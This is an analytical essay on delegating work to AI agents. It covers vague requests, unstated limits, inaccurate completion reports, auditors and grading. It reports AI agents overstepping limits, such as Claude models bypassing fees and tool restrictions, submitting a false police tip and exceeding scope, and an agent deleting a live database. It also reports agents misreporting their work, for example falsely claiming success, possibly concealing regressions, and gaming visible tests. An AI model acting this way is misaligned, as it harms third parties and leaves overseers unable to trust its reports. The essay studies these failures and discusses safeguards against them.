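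Their demonstration used the request "Add Brotli decoding support". Brotli is a way to compress web pages. The agent reported that the feature worked when Brotli was available. The plugin also reported that the project still accepted versions of another library that were too old for the feature. Coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47, and listing the decisions took another 90 seconds and cost $0.17. The demonstration didn't test whether developers read such lists or caught more mistakes with them.

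### When less detail works better

More detail doesn't always produce better code. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on programming problems with and without one of the constraints. Removing the constraint lowered the success rate by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, where a problem is usually a sentence or two, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, where each problem has a long description, a list of constraints and worked examples. Other parts of a long description often supply the missing information. Richter and Papadakis also found that vaguer descriptions did not increase wrong agreement on LiveCodeBench.

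The average change on LiveCodeBench was small because gains partly offset losses: removing a constraint broke about 39 solutions per model and fixed about 29. One of the fixed solutions was for a problem that asked for the shortest trip visiting every city on a road network. The description gave a maximum road length of a billion and included a note warning about numbers too large for the computer to store. With both present, the model used a shortcut that works only for star-shaped networks. Without the maximum, it used a correct general method. Akli and colleagues argue that some words and limits lead a model to use a familiar solution to a different problem.

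They also count the tasks on which at least two models did better and none did worse, finding 33 with vaguer wording and 14 with a constraint removed. They take this as a sign that parts of the original descriptions were misleading. This is less convincing given that, by a rough calculation, about 41 and 23 tasks would have met the same condition if each model's gains and losses had fallen on tasks at random. The road example is plausible, but the counts don't show that vagueness helps systematically.

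The argument for leaner instructions therefore supports removing repetition and hints about method. If the shop owner supplies a sample file, she doesn't need a paragraph describing its columns, but she still needs to specify the time zone if the sample has no order placed near midnight. A correct written specification greatly improved agents' fixes in Ma and colleagues' experiment, so there is little reason to leave out facts that an agent can't find elsewhere.

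### Limits that nobody stated

Leaving out part of the goal causes a different problem from leaving out a limit on what the agent may do. If the owner doesn't mention time zones, she may get the wrong file. If she doesn't tell the agent not to contact customers, it may produce the right file but test the email link by sending it to a real café. Tests of the file won't reveal this, because the harm happened while the agent was making it.

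Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects.

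Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police web page. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam.

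Nobody would think of adding "don't pretend to be a witness" to that list, so a longer list of prohibitions is only a partial solution. Incomplete instructions are a weaker explanation for what the agent did when it met the fee and the limits in the web tool, because those obstacles were evidence that somebody wanted to restrict access.

These reports don't show how common such actions are. In one test that does give a rate, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The goal was clear. But this was a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so the rate is weak evidence of how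 often an agent would exceed its scope when someone asks for an export button.

Access permissions can enforce some limits even if nobody has written them down. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. To prevent this, permissions have to cover every password and key the agent can find, not just the ones its user meant it to have.

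Another program can check each action before the agent takes it. One built by She and colleagues looks for evidence in the user's request and the agent's records to support the agent's choice of tool, the details it enters and its reading of the request. Compared with asking a model to judge each action, this cut errors on unwanted actions from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. It still interrupted 13% of successful runs on the second benchmark, down from 31%. An invented sighting has no source in the records, so a check like this might well have stopped the police tip.

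### Do human developers do the same?

Richter and Papadakis say that developers with an unclear task ask questions, explore alternatives or commit to one reading, much as agents do. None of these experiments included human developers, so they can't show whether agents guess more than people. People do guess, though. Programmers in Lutz's spacecraft study worked from false assumptions about the hardware, and nearly half of the organisations in the NaPiRE survey put incomplete or hidden requirements among their worst problems.

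The resemblance is weaker for unstated limits. Most programmers would know without a written rule that they shouldn't send a false murder tip to test a web form. A programmer at the shop also has years of context, so more of her guesses about the export should be right.

Whether an agent should ask depends on the price of an answer. Let $q$ be the chance that its guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of a question. Asking is worthwhile when

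$$qL > c$$

Suppose answering a question takes five minutes of the owner's time and the agent has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong time zone. If the agent reports its choice and she can have it changed in ten minutes, guessing loses three minutes on average, so the agent should carry on. If it guesses silently and the mistake causes five hours of phone calls in January, guessing loses 90 minutes on average, and the agent should have asked.

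The simulated users in these experiments answer immediately and never get tired. A real owner may be asleep when a question arrives, and the work then stops until morning, which is a good reason for the agent to ask all its questions at the start. People who get too many questions may also stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, though many of those requests may deserve approval.

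Many mistakes are quicker to correct when an agent does the work, because it can rewrite the export in minutes. This favours stating a default over asking, but only for choices the owner can still reverse. The owner can change the time zone, for example, until customers start sending the file to their accountants. The agent should ask first whether Ben can see Ana's home address, because the owner can't take the address back once Ben has downloaded it.

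## Can AI agents tell when their own work is finished?

If an agent picks a time zone for the export and tells the shop owner, this helps her only if its report is accurate. The agent usually also says in the report that the work is finished, and she may read nothing else before accepting the work.

A run can end because the work passes an outside check, because the agent reaches a limit on time or spending, or because the agent decides to stop. Only the last requires the agent to judge its own work. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a set of robot tasks, reaching the goal doesn't end the run, so the agent has to notice that it has succeeded. In *CodeActionBench*, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 hit a limit in 69 of 75 attempts without giving a verdict.

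An agent can be wrong when it declares its work complete. Someone can check that claim against the agent's record (the commands it ran, the files it changed and the results it saw) or against the work itself.

### One report of "Done"

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined conversations between developers and coding agents on public projects. In one of them, a user wanted an agent to update a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a project. Events went like this:

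1. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which passed.
2. It uploaded the result to a new branch in the project's main repository.
3. It reported "Done".
4. The user looked at the pull request, which still showed conflicts with other code.
5. The agent uploaded the work again under the branch name it expected, and the pull request didn't change.
6. It then discovered that the pull request drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. It uploaded the work there and confirmed that the project could now merge it.

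The tests had passed and the first upload had worked. But the agent's conclusion also depended on a false domain assumption, that the pull request was connected to the branch it had uploaded to. The agent would have found the problem if it had looked at the pull request before reporting.

### How often are the reports wrong?

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the work. In 110, the agent said the work was complete although a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour that the software didn't have under some condition, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. Two claims fall into two of these groups. In the remaining claims, the agent misreported what it had seen or done, credited work to the wrong place,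 or gave a faulty technical explanation.

These are shares of the false claims that users noticed. A user is more likely to notice a missing feature than a wrong explanation of a bug, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims.

To see how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues took a separate sample of 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Some did little harm. A wrong file count, for example, need not spoil the work. Sorting out one of the challenged claims took a median of three user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time, though a tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

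The challenged claims came from a larger study, so the two aren't independent. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it did. Agents reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.6% of these episodes. This figure is a share of episodes, not sessions, and excludes any false report the developer believed. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so false reports may not have become more common.

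In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the harder task of building or improving other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. They compared 61 final reports with the records of the work.

| What the agent reported | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| The work was complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work was partly complete or had failed | 21 | 0 |

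If the nine contradictions had been spread across the reports at random, the chance of all nine landing among the 40 would have been less than 2%. But they may have landed there simply because most of this work fell well short of the request, so an agent that admitted a shortfall was very likely to be right. The agents that the builders made from scratch averaged 11 out of 100 on cases the builders hadn't seen.

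Some of the other 31 completion reports may also have been wrong. Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if the record of the work contradicted it, not if the delivered agent later failed on unfamiliar cases.

In four of the nine contradicted reports, the builder said its code worked without having run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A harness could catch this by rejecting any completion report unless the tests have run since the last edit.

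### Claims of success after a failure

Robot tasks make it easier to compare an agent's claim with the outcome, because a hidden program can check where the objects ended up. The table combines published rates with some that follow from them:

| Study | Agent | Runs that succeeded | Success claims that were true | Failed runs that ended in a success claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 70% | 74% | 82.1% |
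| Bai and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 72% | 78% | 70.9% |
| *CodeActionBench* | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 73% | 95% | 15% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | 49% | 73% | 34% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 45% | 73% | 27% |

The 82.1% is a share of failed runs only, and most of that agent's success claims were true. But the claims carried little information. Someone who knew that the agent succeeded 70% of the time should have raised their estimate only to 74% after it claimed success.

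In *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra's claims were much more informative. It had only 20 failures and claimed success after three of them. When Claude Opus 5 gave a verdict on a failed run, it was wrong about 48% of the time, both in Claude Code and in the benchmark's own harness. It seems to do slightly better in Claude Code because more of its failed runs there hit a limit before it could make a claim.

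GPT-6 Astra's results differed greatly between the two studies, so a model's rate of false claims isn't fixed. The studies used different tasks and tools. Asking for an explicit verdict, as in *CodeActionBench*, may also encourage an honest answer, though the study didn't test this.

The agents had usually received enough evidence to recognise their failure when they falsely claimed success. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh AI judge the final images that the agent had received. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model starting with an empty conversation. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without taking another look, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. On a real robot, a program written by Claude Code put down three dominoes without checking the gaps between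 them, and Claude Code wrongly declared the task complete.

### When a narrow check passes

Agents often check something before they report, and then conclude too much from the check. In one case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a plugin for a coding tool and tested it with a stand-in for the tool. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. When the user tried it with the real tool, it hung.

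*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces this kind of mistake through the code. Programs often hold text in memory and send it in batches, and a *flush* command sends it immediately. In Django, a framework for building websites, the flush command on one output object did nothing. The project's test wrote text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether the underlying output had received a flush at any point.

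An agent using a small Qwen model changed the code so that every write triggered a flush, but left the flush command broken. The test and the other official checks passed, and the agent reported a fix. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and called the command alone, no flush happened. The change also caused an error with any output that doesn't support flushing, though such outputs had worked before.

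The test showed that a flush had occurred, and the agent concluded that the flush command worked. A second model, Devstral, repaired the command properly and also passed, so the test result could not distinguish the two patches.

In another case, both models changed how pytest, a testing tool, looks up warnings. Their changes passed the two checks the models could see, and both models finished with the status "fixed", but the project's other tests failed. Running those tests before finishing would have exposed the mistake. Gao used two small models on tasks chosen to show such problems, so the study doesn't measure how often they occur.

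Checking each step doesn't solve this either, because a robot can place every block firmly and still build the wrong structure. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object properly. Agents claimed success in 14 of 16 failed runs without the checks and in 13 of 16 with them.

### Does a separate auditor help?

A fresh model can detect failures that the working agent missed, so one possible remedy is to have a separate auditor decide whether the work is finished.

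Yang and colleagues built an auditor called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's record. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were faulty. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were faulty. These are good results, but the researchers who built the detector also labelled the claims, so the detector and the labels could share some mistakes.

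FaithDetector audits only the report, not the work itself, so an honest report of a useless export would pass. It could catch a claim like the "Done" in the pull request case if the record showed which branch the pull request used.

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for operating ordinary computer programs, splits the job between a planner, an actor and a verifier. The verifier checks the work as it happens, and only it can mark a step as complete. In the paper's example, the actor appeared to have saved an image from an email attachment to use as the desktop wallpaper, but the verifier found no such file on the disk and kept the step open until there was one.

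On 354 runs, this verifier accepted 81% of the tasks that were truly complete, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. Its advantage came from evidence that a screenshot may not show, such as files and command output. But it was no better at rejecting failed runs. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that more than a quarter of the runs it approved had failed. When they examined 83 failed runs, they attributed 30% to the verifier, about the same share as to the planner or the actor.

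The whole system raised one Qwen model's success rate from 31.6% to 62.2%, but raised a stronger model's, MiniMax-M3, only from 75.2% to 78.9%. The system also added planning and memory, so we don't know how much of either gain came from the verifier.

I would still use an auditor for most delegated work, because a second look takes little effort and these auditors caught many mistakes. The auditor should examine what the user will examine, such as the pull request or the button on the live site. It should be able to reject work, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. The *RUIBench* judge shows why both kinds of error matter, since a judge that rejected everything would catch every false claim but would be useless because it would also reject all the finished work.

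### Error, overstatement and concealment

A false completion report can come about in several ways. For the shop's export, they might look like this:

- **Error:** The agent misreads a test result and reports that the export works.
- **Overstatement:** The agent tries the export on an account with twelve orders and reports that it works for every account.
- **Concealment:** The agent notices that the export fails for the café with 3,500 orders and deliberately leaves this out.

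A reader can detect overstatement by comparing an agent's claim with the record of what it checked, but it is much harder to tell from the record why the agent made the claim. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in about 48% of cases of inaccurate self-reporting. The admissions that Yang and colleagues collected don't settle the cause either, because an agent that recognises a mistake when challenged may not have recognised it earlier.

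The robot results look more like carelessness than concealment, since the agents usually hadn't looked again before claiming success. In a more suspicious case from *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted during its work that performance on four practice tasks had got worse in the version it later delivered, but it left all four out of its final report. This could be concealment, but the model may instead have lost track of the note or considered the higher average score more important.

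None of these studies kept the work the same while changing the agent's possible motive. Researchers could do this by, for example, giving an agent the same coding tasks under two descriptions, one of which it might object to. If the agent did worse work under that description without saying so, lack of ability couldn't explain the difference.

An auditor that compares reports with records could miss an agent that gives up early, because the agent can truthfully report that an item is unfinished. To find out whether the agent could have done more, someone has to compare its work with another attempt, either by the same model given a different description or by a different model.

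## Does the record of software projects carry over to tasks given to AI?

An auditor can compare an agent's report with its work, but this won't reveal that the owner asked for the wrong thing. Human software projects have often failed for that reason, so it is tempting to conclude that tasks given to AI will too. This argument from precedent has four premises:

1. Skilled people have tried for decades to write down what finished software must do, and much of it still failed its users because a need was missing, misunderstood or out of date.
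2. These failures came more from the difficulty of knowing and stating what people need than from bad programming.
3. Someone who delegates to an AI agent has the same difficulty.
4. Nothing about AI agents makes up for it.

If all four are true, agents' work will often pass its completion condition without giving the requester what they needed.

There is good evidence that software has often failed its users, though the surveys and error records don't give a rate. The spacecraft errors in Lutz's work and the flight incidents in Rushby's support blaming requirements more than programming. But programmers also prevented many failures by asking questions or using common sense about a vague checklist, so the record partly reflects the people who did the work. Delegating to an agent clearly doesn't remove the difficulty of stating requirements, since an owner who has never thought about time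 zones won't mention them to an agent either.

The weakest premise is that nothing about AI agents makes up for this, because agents make some parts of the problem much easier, though they make others harder.

### Choosing instead of specifying

Brooks argued that clients can't specify a program exactly until they have tried some versions of it. An agent can build five finished exports in an afternoon, and the online shop's owner can pick one and ask for changes. METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, so their results don't show what quick rework could achieve.

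Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated when repeated attempts save time. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. On its 220 public tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI model's attempt. Suppose an expert keeps requesting new attempts until one is good enough. If each attempt has a chance $w$ of being good enough, the expert reviews $1/w$ attempts on average. Ignoring the few minutes the model takes, this saves time when

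$$\frac{109}{w} < 404, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 27\%$$

GPT-5's work beat the human expert's 39% of the time, which would make the expert 1.39 times as fast. GPT-4o's won 12.5% of the time, so using it this way would take more than twice as long as doing the work unaided. Newer models should save more time. But even if every attempt succeeded, the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review, so they could work at most 3.7 times as fast.

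The calculation uses an average chance of success, though a model may fail some tasks every time. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues note. On the other hand, an expert would probably improve the request after each failure, making the next attempt more likely to succeed.

Choosing among versions works well for differences the owner can see. She will notice that one export leaves out cancelled items and another lists them, but she won't notice that all five use Chicago time, because she has no alternative to compare them with. So choosing can replace some of the specification, but not questions about needs that no version meets.

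Reviewing also becomes the bottleneck. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, so it could produce roughly 24 pieces of work in the time an expert needed to review one. The owner may then let another AI model choose among them. Flaws in the check would then matter more than they usually do in a human project, because the winner is whichever version the judging model rates highest, and agents already sometimes game the tests they can see.

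### Smaller tasks and longer reading lists

The surveys of failed requirements mostly describe projects that took teams months. Many delegated tasks take an hour or two, so there is less to misunderstand and less time for needs to change. In GDPval, AI models' win rates against experts were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test in which 12 junior accountants did simplified, well-defined accounting tasks. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The record of large software projects is probably too pessimistic a guide to tasks like these.

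Agents can also read every document a company has, which few analysts have time to do. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps agents. Professionals in healthcare and finance wrote 130 tasks with short requests, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval. Each task came with a folder averaging about 20 or 26 files, depending on the field, and many of the files were irrelevant.

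In one task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out today. The answer is in a picture of a price screen, which quotes a share in South African cents. Somebody entered the price as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million.

An attempt passed only if it met every criterion on a list, typically about 50 long. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. The median system passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. The standard is harsh, and many professionals might fail it too. An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, independent of the others, would pass about 22% of the time.

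But relaxing the standard can let a serious mistake pass, because the criteria have equal weight. In the fund task, a memo could identify the error but recommend releasing the reports once someone confirmed the currency, without waiting for a correction. It would miss one of 20 criteria and pass at a 95% threshold, although the client might still receive reports that overstate the fund by $25.7 million.

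The results show that access to the documents doesn't replace the context that colleagues share, though the agents couldn't ask anyone for clarification, so the results don't show what an agent could learn by questioning the whole office. Patwardhan and colleagues found something similar when they cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

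Context also includes what the requester doesn't know to ask. In the tax version of Surge AI's benchmark *DAYJOB* (2026), a client named Anna, who has moved out of her home, asks whether selling it in October or January would be better for taxes. An agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a large tax break. But it didn't mention that she would stop satisfying the rule the following August, which she would need to know if the sale fell through.

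### Grading work that has no tests

A program can check whether an export's totals add up, but not whether a legal memo is good. Researchers grade work like the memo either by asking experts which of two pieces is better or by checking each piece against a list of criteria.

In GDPval, experts compared unlabelled work by people and AI models, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Picking winners at random would have produced 50% agreement. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models.

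Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the expert judged the model's version better after all.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used newer AI judges on GDPval tasks and still found disagreement. Three of the judges agreed with one another 72–77% of the time, and one matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

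Lists of criteria can produce much better agreement. Experts almost always agreed when they graded reports, slides and spreadsheets that depend on visual material such as floor plans and X-rays for *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026). But in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders who scored the same answers often differed by more than ten percentage points.

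| Study | What counted as agreement | Between experts | Experts and automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Preferring the same piece of work | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Singh and colleagues | Same yes-or-no verdict on a criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points of each other | 46.7% | 40% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the graders. Agreement is high in *MKA* because so much work went into the criteria. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, solving it and then writing about 71 criteria that stated the expected values. The automated grader didn't need the original files. But an owner usually delegates a task to avoid solving it herself, so she won't have a list like this when the agent starts.

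People can also agree on every criterion and still miss what makes work good. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that when people scored answers against a list of criteria, their scores ranked an excellent answer above a good one in only 53% of 30 tasks, about as often as guessing would. Some criteria are hard to judge, too. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, agreement between raters was only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated judge matched the raters' majority vote on 92% of criteria, but the paper notes that a majority is easier to match than individuals.

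Automated graders are more useful for ranking AI systems than for deciding whether to accept a particular report, as an owner must. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared automated scores for 72 research reports with the average ratings of three experts and found correlations of about 0.8, which is good enough for ranking.

AI graders may also be less reliable on work done by AI, which is the work that matters here. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, an AI judge's scores for whether the result was correct correlated with experts' scores at 0.76 on answers written by people, but only 0.62 on answers written by AI models.

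A standing checklist can still help in these fields. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general one that included converting each document to images and checking them for layout faults. The model then looked at its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. But 64% of its slide decks still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%, so the model often looked at a fault without fixing it.

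Outside software, then, the precedent may be too optimistic. Programmers at least had tests that gave the same answer twice.

### Do limits protect people when the goal is wrong?

A poor completion condition can cause harm even if the agent has little time, money or authority, because the harm comes from people using the finished work. Suppose the shop's owner gives an agent two hours, $20 and read-only access to the orders. It finishes in 40 minutes for $3, but Ben's file contains Ana's home address. The limits prevented the agent from deleting the database or running up a large bill, but they didn't prevent this error.

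Drexler expected bounded tasks to give AI systems little reason to gather resources, but didn't rely on bounds alone. In the services model, competing systems also check one another, and people make the strategic decisions. Drexler conceded that these features "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling a powerful general agent, and that AI services could help bad actors.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, writes in a summary of Drexler's report that a system with a bounded task won't pursue subgoals such as acquiring resources unless they help with the task before it ends. That exception applied in 2026 to Claude models that got around a fee or a limit in their own tools. Their tasks were short, but getting around the obstacle helped them finish.

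In the discussion below the summary, Wei Dai asks why limits on a service that only writes plans would stop it from answering a request for a plan to cure cancer with one that kills everyone and deceives anyone who might object. Shah replies that the dangerous subgoals are now "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner. Shah thinks this makes them easier to deal with, since people can inspect a plan or ask for one based on a sensible interpretation of the request, but admits to having trouble explaining why. Shah also agrees that Drexler's arguments on this point aren't strong enough to convince everyone. Peter McCluskey suggests that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad and want people to divide it into narrower tasks.

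In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo doubts that dividing tasks will work well enough. Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks also don't split neatly. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing the essay, and doesn't see how separate services could share that impression. A service that coordinates the others might also need long-running goals of its own.

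Ngo expects efficiency to push people out of the process too. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and the remaining system may end up with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

Dai and Ngo had much more powerful systems in mind than one that exports orders, but the export has the same basic weakness. Limiting the agent's work doesn't limit the effects of its output. Ngo's point about efficiency also applies already, because an owner who receives 24 reports in the time it takes to read one will be tempted to stop reading them.

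Limits are still worth having. They work best when they stop the output from taking effect, for instance by keeping the export off the live site until someone has reviewed Ben's file. But the protection then depends on that person recognising the problem.

### Specifying authority along with success

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that requirements documents cover together what an agent may do, who oversees it and how people take back control. They call these decisions the delegated-autonomy boundary and say that teams currently bury them in prompts and tool settings.

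They propose two documents. One records why the job needs an agent at all, including a measurable advantage fixed in advance. The other sets out the agent's goal, its authority, what it may remember, when it hands over to a person, how people monitor it and what happens when the model changes. For an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, the core might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
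| Success | Every medication discrepancy is resolved or passed to a clinician, the discharge is complete, and a clinician has signed it off |
| Stop | Chart data has been missing for two hours, a system is down, or a clinician takes over |
| May do alone | Read the chart and compare medication lists |
| May only propose | Discharge instructions |
| May never do | Sign discharge orders or change standing medication orders |

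Passing a discrepancy to a clinician counts as success here, so the agent has less reason to invent an answer. Arora and colleagues also say the requirements should specify whether the agent keeps trying. Both ideas are sensible, but a clinician's signature doesn't show that the patient understood the instructions. The proposal also advises against using an agent when nobody can verify the outcome, which would rule out some of the professional work that graders disagree about.

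Arora and colleagues offer thin evidence for their method. They consulted two senior practitioners and worked through two examples, and they present their documents as a starting point for testing. In one example, they reject a code-review agent because a simpler AI tool would do, so the method can at least rule out an agent that isn't needed.

### Designing for regret

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, concentrate on when an agent should hand over to a person. Before release, designers look for situations in which the system could do its job and still cause harm, and compare each action with a safer alternative. They then set thresholds for a "regret" score. Below the first, the agent carries on. Above it, the agent becomes more cautious, and above a second threshold a person takes over. The score is

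$$\min\left(1, \frac{P \times S}{T}\right)$$

where $P$ grows with the number of times the agent has recently prompted the user, $S$ reflects slow replies, refusals and abandoned tasks, and $T$ is the user's remaining trust. In an example from elderly care, a resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a reminder instead of the expected five. After two unanswered prompts the score is 0.27, and after five it is 0.56, just below the first threshold of 0.6.

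The advantage is that the score can rise even if a sensor has failed and everything looks normal. But it measures regret narrowly, by how the user responds. Ana never deals with the export agent, so her leaked address wouldn't raise the score.

In 100 simulated runs, this method had a silent failure rate of zero, compared with 96% for a method that relied on sensors. Since the simulation used the researchers' own equations and assumed that users resisted 70% of the time, it mainly shows that the design works as intended. The researchers also applied the score to recordings of seven AI models responding to 208 harmful requests. Refusals increased only for the two models that already refused more than 80% of the time, one of which went from 84.1% to 90.9%. Because all the requests were harmful, this test doesn't measure how often the method would interrupt ordinary work.

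This lack of field evidence is typical. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that few had evidence from real engineering work or long-term use. Requirements received the least attention in the papers and testing the most.

### What would show that the precedent is misleading?

Higher benchmark scores alone wouldn't settle it, because a benchmark can only reward meeting needs that its designers thought of. These observations would be more convincing:

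- **Choosing works as well as specifying.** One group of shop owners writes a specification, and another picks from five finished exports. A year later, both groups' accountants have equally few complaints.
- **Short requests work as well as long ones.** Newer models do equally well on the full and shortened versions of GDPval's requests, including on tasks they couldn't have seen in training.
- **Agents find the missing needs.** An agent that interviews the shop's staff and customers discovers as many real needs as an experienced analyst does, including some that nobody mentioned at first.
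- **More attempts don't weaken the check.** Work that passes after 1,000 attempts serves its users as often as work that passes the first time.
- **The causes of failure change.** When accepted work later causes trouble, investigators usually find that the request was adequate and the agent carried it out badly.

If agents usually failed because they carried out good requests badly, better models could prevent most failures without anyone writing better requirements. To find out whether this is why agents fail, researchers would have to follow delegated work for months after someone accepted it. For the export, that means at least until the accountants open the files in January.
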